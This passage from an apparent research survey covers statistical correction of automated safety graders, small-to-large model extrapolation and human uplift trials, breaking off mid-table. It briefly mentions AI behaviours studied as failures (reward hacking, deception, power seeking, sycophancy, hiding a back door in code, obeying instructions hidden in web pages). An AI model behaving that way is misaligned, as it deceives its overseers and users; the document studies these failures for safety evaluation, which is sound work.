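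Automated graders and people reached the same conclusion in a large check that OpenAI published in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that teaches models to help as far as they safely can, instead of either complying fully or refusing. An automated grader with access to OpenAI's content policy rated GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained this way, safer than the older o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and by 10 points on malicious ones.

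To check this, OpenAI drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool and had three to five people review each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which response. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. A more controlled comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers rated 90% of responses as safe for the version trained with the new method and 87% for the version trained with the old one.

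The reviewers applied their own judgement and never saw the content policy, so their agreement with the grader on which model was safer didn't depend on OpenAI's definition of safety. That makes the agreement more convincing, but it makes the check less useful for measuring the grader's errors, since a reviewer and the grader could disagree about a response simply because they defined safety differently. Yuan and colleagues also compare overall scores, so the grader could have a bias of several points for both models and still rank them correctly.

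## Correcting an automated grader with human labels

A tester can use human labels to measure how large a grader's errors are and then correct its results. Several methods do this, but each can give a less accurate failure rate than the human labels alone. The evidence in this section comes from statistical theory and from tests on AI outputs, though few of those tests involved safety grading.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

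Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, in 2023. Experts label n randomly chosen outputs. The grader labels the same n outputs and N others. The tester then takes three steps:

1. Calculate the share of the N outputs that the grader flags.
2. On the n outputs that both have labelled, subtract the experts' unsafe rate from the grader's. This estimates the proxy bias.
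3. Subtract the estimated bias from the grader's rate on the N outputs.

Suppose the grader flags 15.2% of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. On 50 other outputs, which experts also label, the grader flags 8 (16%) and the experts flag 6 (12%). We estimate that the grader overstates the unsafe rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 11.2%.

The correction adjusts the experts' 12% failure rate using the grader's judgments of the same 50 outputs. The grader flagged a slightly larger share of the 50 than of the 10,000, so the 50 probably have a slightly higher failure rate than the 10,000, and the correction lowers the experts' rate accordingly.

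The corrected estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the grader is, as long as the experts label a random sample. The human labels in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* over-represent disputed outputs, so they would need reweighting.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. Let Y be 1 if the experts call an output unsafe and 0 if they don't, and let F be the grader's verdict on the same scale. Dorner and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

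variance = Var(F)/N + Var(F − Y)/n

The mean of the human labels alone has variance Var(Y)/n. With many grader labels, the correction therefore helps only if Var(F − Y) is smaller than Var(Y).

In the running example, the model is unsafe 10% of the time, and the grader catches 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 8% of safe ones. Without the correction, the variance is Var(Y) = 0.0900. With the correction, it is the variance of F − Y, which is +1 for the 7.2% of outputs that are false flags and −1 for the 2% that are misses. This comes to 0.092 − 0.052² = 0.0893, so the correction gains almost nothing. If the model were unsafe only 5% of the time, the variance would be 0.082 with the correction and 0.048 without it, so the human labels alone would be clearly better.

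### Giving the grader less weight

A tuned version of PPI gives the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' rate on n + λ × (grader's rate on N − grader's rate on n)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned version. With λ at 0.5, the estimate in the example above is 12 + 0.5 × (15.2 − 16), or 11.6%. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(F))

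where Cov(Y, F) is the covariance, which measures how far the two verdicts vary together. Any λ between zero and 2λ* improves on the human labels, and any λ above 2λ* does harm. Untuned PPI therefore makes the estimate worse whenever λ* is below 0.5. In the running example λ* is 0.0648/0.1289, or about 0.50, which is why the untuned correction gained so little.

With the best λ, the variance per label falls from 0.0900 to 0.0574. The typical error with 50 human labels falls from 4.2 points to 3.4, as if the tester had about 78 labels. Dorner and colleagues show that the *sample efficiency factor*, the number by which a method effectively multiplies the human labels, is at most

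1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the experts' and the grader's verdicts. Here ρ² is 0.36 and the factor is 1.57. More grader labels can't raise it any further.

The table uses the same grader on models with different failure rates and assumes unlimited grader labels.

| True unsafe rate | ρ² | Best λ | 50 human labels are worth, untuned | 50 human labels are worth, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
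| 1% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 7 | 53 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 29 | 66 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 50 | 78 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 91 | 105 |

Tuned PPI also keeps its advantage as the number of human labels grows. With 400 labels, averaging the human rate with the grader's biased rate at the ideal weight reduces the typical error only from 1.5 points to 1.4. Tuned PPI reduces it to 1.2, and the tester doesn't need to know the bias.

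### Why the gain is often less than a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using only the same yes-or-no verdicts from random samples can do better than PPI with the best λ. They also prove that the factor can't exceed two when the grader is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In a safety test, success means a safe output, so the second condition is that the grader makes mistakes at least as often as the model gives unsafe outputs.

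For example, suppose a model is unsafe 2% of the time, and a grader catches every failure but wrongly flags an equal number of safe outputs. It agrees with the experts 98% of the time, but half of its flags are wrong, and the factor is 1.96. A grader that flags a random 2% of this model's outputs still agrees with the experts 96% of the time and has no bias, but it is useless because its correlation with them is zero.

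The limit rises gradually as the grader improves. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, PPI can achieve at most a factor of four.

In the experiments, the factor mostly stayed below two. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six chat models, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to an answer. This raised the factor for every model. It rose to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was somewhat weaker than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger.

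They name several exceptions. Grading may be much easier than the task, or there may be enough data to train a specialised grader. A tester can also divide the outputs into groups and sample from each, and the condition may then fail within some groups. But in their tests on leading models, PPI rarely more than doubled the value of the labels compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.

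### Whether the limit applies to safety grading

The limit applies to a safety grader unless the grader makes mistakes less often than the model fails. This is true whichever of the two is more capable, although Dorner and colleagues present their result as one about evaluating frontier models.

OpenAI's reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses to prompts about illicit behaviour as safe. To avoid the limit for a model like that, a grader would have to agree with people more than 90% of the time. At the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, their four safety graders would agree 79% to 89% of the time, and the best possible factors would be 1.1 to 1.7. At the error rates that RAND found on agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 would agree 91% of the time, just enough to avoid the limit, but its factor would be only about 1.5. All these error rates come from small samples.

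The four counts in *SARSteer* show that a grader's usefulness depends on how many outputs are unsafe. People called 37% of the 500 sampled outputs unsafe, and the grader's verdicts correlate with theirs well enough to reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of 3.1. With the same error rates, the factor would be 1.3 if 5% of outputs were unsafe and 1.1 if 2% were. A tester who validates a grader on a sample with many failures could therefore greatly overestimate how many human labels it will save on a safer model.

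A much better grader could save far more. One that catches 95% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags only 0.5% of safe ones would have a factor of about 9.7 for a model that fails 10% of the time. But its factor would fall to 2.6 for a model that fails 1% of the time and to 1.9 for one that fails 0.5%. The limit therefore probably applies to most safety tests in which failures are rare.

### The cost of estimating λ

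All these figures assume that the tester knows the best λ. In practice, the tester has to estimate it from the same scarce human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that tuned PPI always improves on human labels alone, but their proof covers only the limit of very large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what happens with a limited number of labels. If the data are normally distributed and the tester uses every label both to estimate λ and to calculate the rate, tuned PPI helps only when the correlation is above

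1/√(n − 2)

A safer procedure, called *cross-fitting*, estimates λ on half the labels and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This keeps the estimate unbiased but raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2). With 50 labels, the threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.21, still well below the running example's 0.60.

But yes-or-no verdicts aren't normally distributed, and these thresholds are too optimistic for rare failures. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance formula for cross-fitted PPI that works for any kind of data, assuming unlimited grader labels. In the running example, the correction starts to help at 10 human labels according to the normal threshold, but at about 30 according to the exact formula. With 20 labels, the correction increases the variance by 16%. With 50 labels, the correction makes them worth about 59, not 78.

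Rarer failures raise the break-even point further. With the same grader, breaking even takes about 60 labels for a model that is unsafe 5% of the time and about 270 for one that is unsafe 1% of the time. The estimate of λ depends heavily on the unsafe outputs in the labelled sample, and a sample of 50 outputs from the 1% model has about a 60% chance of containing none.

In the experiments in *No Free Lunch*, PPI also needed more labels than the normal thresholds suggest. With protein data and a correlation of 0.81, cross-fitted PPI was more accurate than the trusted labels alone with 20 or more labels. The version without cross-fitting needed only 10 and generally had lower error than the cross-fitted version, but its confidence intervals were too narrow. At 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the trusted labels alone. The usual formula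 for these intervals subtracts the grader's estimated benefit from the variance. Because that estimated benefit can never be negative, the intervals look narrower even when the grader makes PPI less accurate.

The harm from tuned PPI is often modest. If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, cross-fitted PPI with n labels multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of about 4% with 50 labels. Mani and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range of grader quality in advance and calculating which method does best across it. In their illustration, no method was best across the whole range with 20 labels, but tuned PPI was best across it with 50.

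### Correcting with the grader's error rates

Another correction uses the grader's catch rate, c, and false flag rate, f. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − f)/(c − f)

In the running example, this gives (15.2 − 8)/(80 − 8), or 10%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for automated graders.

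But dividing by c − f magnifies errors in the estimates of c and f. If experts label 50 outputs and find 5 unsafe, the corrected estimate in the running example is typically off by about 5.6 points, compared with 4.2 for the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which their correction has a smaller variance than human labels. To meet it, a grader that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs must be right more than 85% of the time in the easiest case, when half the outputs are unsafe. The threshold rises to about 93% if 10% are unsafe, and 99% if 1% are.

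Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Even GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judges.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples and an imperfect grader, the error-rate correction always has a higher variance than untuned PPI. They compared the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and between 41 and 49 human labels for each pair of models. Their 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the error-rate correction, 35 to 44 with untuned PPI and 27 to 30 with tuned PPI.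 By the ordinary formula, the human labels alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so even tuned PPI apparently gave no improvement over the labels alone in this test. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate.

The choice of correction can also affect whether a model passes a safety threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the grader's error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit into the rate the grader would report at that limit, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about c and f. In the running example, a limit of 15% becomes a reported rate of 18.8%. With 400 human labels, the threshold drops to about 16.3%, and the model passes if the grader's reported rate is below that.

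The true rate is 10%, so the model should pass. According to the formulas, it would pass about 75% of the time with this test, 91% with human labels alone and 99% with tuned PPI. Feng and colleagues likewise found that tests based on PPI usually beat their own, including on SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts. They prefer to estimate the error rates explicitly because this shows how a judge goes wrong and helps a tester choose a better one. They also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or there are very few human labels.

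### When the evaluated model changes

The main argument for using error rates is that a tester may be able to reuse them. Lee and colleagues point out that each correction relies on something different staying the same between the outputs that people labelled and the new ones. In the table, a tester takes accurate estimates from the running example's model, which is unsafe 10% of the time, and applies them to two new models without labelling any of their outputs. The first is unsafe 2% of the time, and the grader's error rates are unchanged. The second is the earlier model with subtler failures. It is unsafe 12% of the time, and the grader catches 60% of its failures and wrongly flags 5% of its safe outputs.

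| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate when the truth is 2% | Estimate when the truth is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | Nothing carried over | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Untuned PPI | The proxy bias | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Tuned PPI | The experts' rate minus λ times the grader's rate | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Error-rate correction | The catch rate and the false flag rate | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The error-rate correction is exactly right for the first model but the furthest off for the second. The uncorrected grader is most accurate for the second model only because its misses and false flags nearly cancel out.

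Real graders' error rates often change between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes part of graders' loss of accuracy on new models to differences in how those models write. In Fiedler's MMLU-Pro case study, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Two judges' uncorrected verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 22 and 33 points behind. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

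Fiedler suggests checking c − f for each model before sharing error rates. On biology, the check gave a clear warning, with c − f between 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma and between 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. It gave no warning on mathematics questions, where the two models' values didn't differ significantly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 and 9 points behind when the models were almost exactly tied. The check also requires human labels for every model, which reduces how much human labeling sharing can avoid.

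Reusing old labels in tuned PPI doesn't avoid the problem. If c and f are all that stay the same, the estimate is unbiased only when λ equals 1/(c − f), which turns PPI into the error-rate correction.

### Correcting verdicts group by group

The corrections so far adjust an average rate, which can leave the grader too strict on some kinds of output and too lenient on others. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts individual verdicts, using a judge that estimates the probability that people will prefer the first of two answers. The judge is *calibrated* if, when it gives a probability of 70%, people choose the first answer 70% of the time. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds within many overlapping groups, such as comparisons where the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family.

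The software starts with the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It uses human labels to search for combinations of confidence and difference where the judge is systematically wrong, and adjusts the confidence there. The tester doesn't have to name these combinations, although doing so reduced the errors further in the experiments.

Across five datasets, calibration error fell by a median of about 64% for answer order and 60% for answer length. For model family, which only four datasets recorded, it fell by a median of about 46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. On one dataset of 73,900 comparisons, which used safety-related prompts, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. But the researchers counted the more helpful answer as correct, not the safer one, so this result doesn't show that the method improves safety grading.

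The method also needs a lot of human labels. Its largest gains came on the larger datasets, and other methods sometimes matched or beat it on the two smallest, which had about 3,000 and 709 comparisons. Its guarantee is weaker for rare groups. For a group one-hundredth the size of another, with a similar spread of confidence scores, the bound on the remaining error is about ten times as loose. That is a problem for safety testers, who may care most about a rare kind of failure. The software also can't correct a bias if neither the judge's confidence nor the summary of the answers reflects it.

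A tester could use the adjusted scores as the grader's verdicts in tuned PPI. The estimate would remain unbiased even if the adjustment were poor, and a good adjustment would raise the scores' correlation with the human labels, so the tester would need fewer labels for the same precision. The tester would have to use separate human labels to fit the adjustment and to correct the estimate, or use a form of cross-fitting. Otherwise, the adjusted grader would look more accurate on the labelled outputs than on the rest, and the correction would underestimate its bias.

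## Using smaller models to predict how a larger model will behave

The corrections in the previous section all need human labels for outputs of the model under evaluation. Testers can't collect those labels before the large model exists, and they can rarely afford to retrain it to test every idea for making it safer. Small models are much cheaper to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training a 1-billion-parameter language model once costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million, if training data grows in proportion to model size.

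The experiments in this section were all on language models, but most measured general abilities or *loss* (how badly a model predicts text). Only one, from Anthropic, measured safety failures.

### Three uses for a small model

A tester may use a small model to predict the larger model's failure rate, to find which of several training changes will reduce failures most, or to check whether a behaviour occurs at all.

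Predicting the failure rate is the hardest, because every relevant difference between the two models adds error to the prediction. One such difference is ability. A model that can't write working code can't hide a working back door in it, so it would pass a sabotage test that a larger model might fail. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't study a behaviour that emerges only above a certain model size by testing smaller models.

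A failure can also become more common as models grow, then less common as they grow further. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page. A very small model might miss them, a medium-sized one might obey them, and a large one might recognise the trick. A tester who had tried only the two smaller models would expect the large one to do worst.

The two models may also have been trained differently. König and colleagues warn that newer published models tend to combine new designs with new training data, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Similarly, a tester who compares a company's small model from last year with its large model from this year may mistake a change in safety training for an effect of size. Substitutes that take less compute than full training can also mislead. Privacy researchers often train a finished model on private text several times,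 instead of including the text once when training a model from scratch. This tends to overstate how much private information a model leaks.

Choosing between training changes is easier in one respect, because a constant bias doesn't affect the ranking, as with automated graders. But the ranking can be wrong if a change relies on an ability that the small model lacks. For example, teaching a model to check its answers against a written policy won't help if it can't understand the policy. The ranking can also be wrong if the large model already does what the change would teach it, since it then has nothing to gain.

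A small model can be most useful when it shows the behaviour the tester is looking for. The tester can then run the same prompts on the large model to see whether it does the same thing. If the small model doesn't show the behaviour, the tester learns little about the large one, because the small model may not be capable of it.

### Predicting a rate from a trend

Developers often test several small models and extend the trend to a larger one. This can predict loss very well. König and colleagues cite a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

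But a failure rate is more like a score on a particular task, and task scores are much less regular than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

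The trend on a single task can also depend on how researchers set up the study. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another. The two studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss. A study with a wider range of models showed the trend more clearly. A safety tester who tries three small models of similar quality could also miss a trend.

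These tasks all measured abilities, so the 39% may not apply to safety failures. By 2023, researchers had already documented tasks on which larger models did worse, and others on which scores fell with size and then recovered. Those models are now obsolete, so the results don't show which tasks would behave this way today. But a tester still can't rule out a reversal by testing only small models. König and colleagues conclude that only further experiments at a larger size can show whether a result carries over.

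### Anthropic's test of safety training

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested whether safety training carries over to larger models. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the small model with each one for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. From the leading methods, the researchers picked the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and applied it to a larger model.

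The last column of the table shows, for the small model only, what share of the gap between the original safety score and a perfect score the winning method closed on the agents' benchmarks.

| Failure | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio | Gap closed in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 79% |
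| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 26% |

In all ten cases, the selected method also improved the larger model's score on the unseen benchmark. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 tries to provoke the failure in conversation and grades the result. At both sizes, the trained models were safer than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

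Four of the ten tests moved the method to a different model family, including the test with the largest size ratio, so the methods could also work despite some differences in training. This may be partly because 74% of the methods the agents proposed trained a model on examples it had generated itself, so the examples could adapt to the new model.

The study shows that a method chosen on a small model can help a larger one. But it tested only one method per failure on the larger model, so it doesn't show that small models rank methods correctly. The runner-up on the small model might have worked better on the larger model.

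The choice of tests also made transfer more likely. The researchers used a benchmark only if the small model's safety score was between 0.05 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the lower limit because a score near zero might reflect a missing ability. The upper limit excluded failures the small model rarely showed, which would include any it was too weak to commit. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to frontier models. In separate experiments on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents searched for methods on those models directly, so the improvements they achieved aren't evidence of transfer from small models.

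Even without a change in model size, the benchmark ranking separated poor methods from decent ones but did not clearly separate decent ones from the best. Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the ranking for two failures, prompt injection and deception, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For prompt injection, the original model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7.

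### Choosing training data from small runs

Researchers have done much more thorough tests of rankings for the text used in models' initial training. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one, as measured by ten multiple-choice tests. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

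That is a good result for so little computing. By the usual formula, each small run takes about 2% of the computing of a large one, so trying all 25 collections takes a little over half the computing of a single large run. The predictions are still wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs. Some of these were probably close calls, since retraining the same large model could change its scores by a couple of points.

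Success depended heavily on the test. Tiny models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. On BoolQ, the only useful predictions came from partly trained versions of the large model itself. A tester therefore can't assume that an average success rate of 80% applies to a particular safety benchmark.

Magnusson and colleagues found that small models gave better predictions on some tests when scored by the probability they assigned to the correct answer instead of by the number of correct answers they gave. A safety tester could likewise measure the probability that a small model assigns to a harmful answer, even if it never gives one.

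A model can also be too small to predict a larger model's results well. *Olmix* (2026) compared small models with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures of text. The rank correlation between their results was about 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) found that a simple formula fitted to 1-million-parameter models recovered most of the ranking at larger sizes. However, the paper tested only 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters, too few to tell which of three formulas worked best.

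### How training settings can change the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every text collection at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that a developer would tune the settings to suit the chosen data. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on a well-known text collection and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original collection gave better results at one *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step changes the model, but the other version did better at a slightly higher rate.

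Their explanation starts from the effect of a single training step with learning rate η:

change in loss ≈ −η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature

Alignment measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and curvature measures how quickly the benefit wears off as the step gets longer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that collection X has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 4, while collection Y has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, X reduces the loss by 0.0098 and Y by 0.0080. At 0.2, the ranking reverses, with X reducing the loss by 0.12 and Y by 0.14.

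Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models with very low learning rates. They tested this on 23 versions of training data, tuning the larger models separately for each one. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three small models. This may not work for safety tests, because a model trained this way learns very little and might never show the failure the tester wants to reduce.

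*Small-Scale Experiments* also finds that small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. A tester who tries four random settings therefore has a 72% chance of finding none that come close for the smaller model, and a 27% chance for the larger one. One training change may then look better than another only because it happened to be tested with better settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues could fit a reliable trend across sizes with 256 settings per size, but not with 4 or 16.

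Careful tuning doesn't make long extrapolations reliable. The same researchers compared two language model designds by extending both trends far beyond the sizes they had trained. One design stayed ahead when they assumed that both would eventually reach the same loss, but the other eventually overtook it when they let the final losses differ. They recommend small experiments mainly for comparing model designs with the training data held fixed, because loss is no longer a reliable guide to abilities when the data changes. Safety training usually changes the data. In *DataDecide*, eight methods of extrapolating across sizes did no better than ranking the data collections at a single size with the same amount of computing.

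### Comparisons with ignoring the small runs

These success rates don't show whether small runs improve a prediction that already uses large ones. Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Data Mixture Optimization*. They trained 472 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of five text sources. They then fitted a surrogate model, a small neural network, to predict each model's results from its size, training length and mixture.

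The target-only baseline learned from half of the 1-billion-parameter runs and predicted the other half. Yen and colleagues then added smaller runs. The table gives R², the share of variation the predictions explained, for five of the ten predicted quantities.

| Quantity predicted | Large runs only | With 700-million-parameter runs added | With all smaller runs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on ArXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
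| Loss on Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loss on GitHub code | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ARC Easy score | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| HellaSwag score | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On average, adding small runs didn't make the prediction worse for any of the ten quantities, so there was no sign of negative transfer. But nearly all the improvement came from models with 700 million parameters, which aren't much cheaper to train than the target, rather than from the much smaller models. The comparison also didn't count the cost of the extra data, whereas Toal's engineering experiments held the budget fixed. Yen and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same money on more large runs would have helped as much.

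They also used Bayesian optimization to search for the best mixture and choose the size of each training run. This found the best mixture 2.6 times as fast as a method that varied only the length of training, and 3.3 times as fast as random search. They ran the searches on a simulator fitted to the 472 runs because training a real model at each step would have been too expensive. Real training runs could be less predictable.

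*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) compares learning a policy on a small model with learning it on the large one. The policy decides which old training examples to repeat while a model learns new tasks, so that the model doesn't forget the old tasks. Choosing the examples at random gave an 8-billion-parameter model an average score of 57.6. A policy learned on a 410-million-parameter model raised this to 66.9, and one learned on the 8-billion-parameter model itself raised it to 68.1. The small model provided 89% of the improvement that came from learning on the large one, with about a fiftieth of the total compute. The two models came from different families, as in some of Anthropic's tests. This is encouraging for choosing a training method, but it doesn't test whether the small model could have predicted the score of 66.9.

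### A worked example with four training changes

Suppose a developer has tried three training changes on both a small and a large model, and a fourth only on the small one. The table shows how much each change reduces the failure rate, in percentage points. The fourth change would reduce the large model's failure rate by 15 points, but the developer doesn't know this.

| Training change | Reduction in the small model | Reduction in the large model |
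|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 14 |
| C | 10 | 16 |
| D | 40 | 15 (not yet measured) |

The developer could predict the effect of D in three ways:

- Copying the small model's result gives 40 points, which is off by 25.
- Fitting a line to the three pairs gives 18 − 0.2 × 40 = 10 points, which is off by 5.
- Ignoring the small model and averaging the large model's results gives 14 points, which is off by 1.

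The last of these is the target-only baseline, so both ways of using the small model cause negative transfer. Yet the fitted line would have passed the earlier checks on the paired results. The correlation is −1, so r² is 1. If we hide one pair at a time, the line through the other two predicts the hidden result exactly, while the average of the other two is off by 3 points for A and for C.

Relying on the small model does less harm if the developer only wants to choose a change. D does best on the small model and reduces failures in the large model by 15 points, one less than the best option, C. Without D, the developer would choose A and lose 4 points.

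Three pairs can't establish that the relationship between the two models is real. If the two sets of results were unrelated, the three changes would still come out in the same or exactly reversed order a third of the time. The earlier formula for the margin of error of a correlation divides by √(n − 3), so it gives no finite margin with three pairs.

The differences between the large model's results may also be noise. Suppose the model fails 30% of the time before training, and the developer measures its failure rate on 200 transcripts after each change. The 4-point difference between the measured effects of A and C then has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so all three changes could be equally effective.

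The three pairs also can't show whether the line continues to 40, since the largest reduction they include in the small model is 30. If the true effect of D were below 12 points, the line would predict it better than the average would. If it were above 27, even copying the small model's result would be more accurate than using the average. More runs of the small model can't settle which is true, but training the large model with D would.

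## Automated tests as stand-ins for trials with people

Training the large model shows what that model does, but not what people can do with it. Measuring that requires a trial with people. Because these trials are slow and rare, testers often treat benchmark scores as forecasts of trial results. This section draws on such trials, human reviews of AI-written software, and some arithmetic on the published figures.

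### What an uplift trial measures

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift", the gain people get from using an AI, as a primary term because the word doesn't specify what quantity a study estimates. An AI that raises a success rate from 1% to 5% and one that raises it from 50% to 54% both add 4 percentage points, but the ratio of the success rates is 5 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the AI has given people a new capability.

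They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. A benchmark tests only the AI alone, whereas uplift is the difference between how people perform with the AI and without it. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and people using it answer 60% correctly. The benchmark score is 80% regardless of how people do without the model, but the uplift is 50 percentage points if people with only a search engine answer 10% correctly, and zero if they answer 60% correctly.

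### From a model's knowledge to a person's success

A person also has to get the knowledge out of the model, and may need practical skill and time to use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a trial that needed no laboratory skill. They gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI. The novices apparently missed some of the models' knowledge because they asked poor questions or didn't recognise good answers.

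In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the models also gave bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one task. Part of that task, choosing the right materials and method, needed only a computer.

| Stage | Participants with AI |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
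| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

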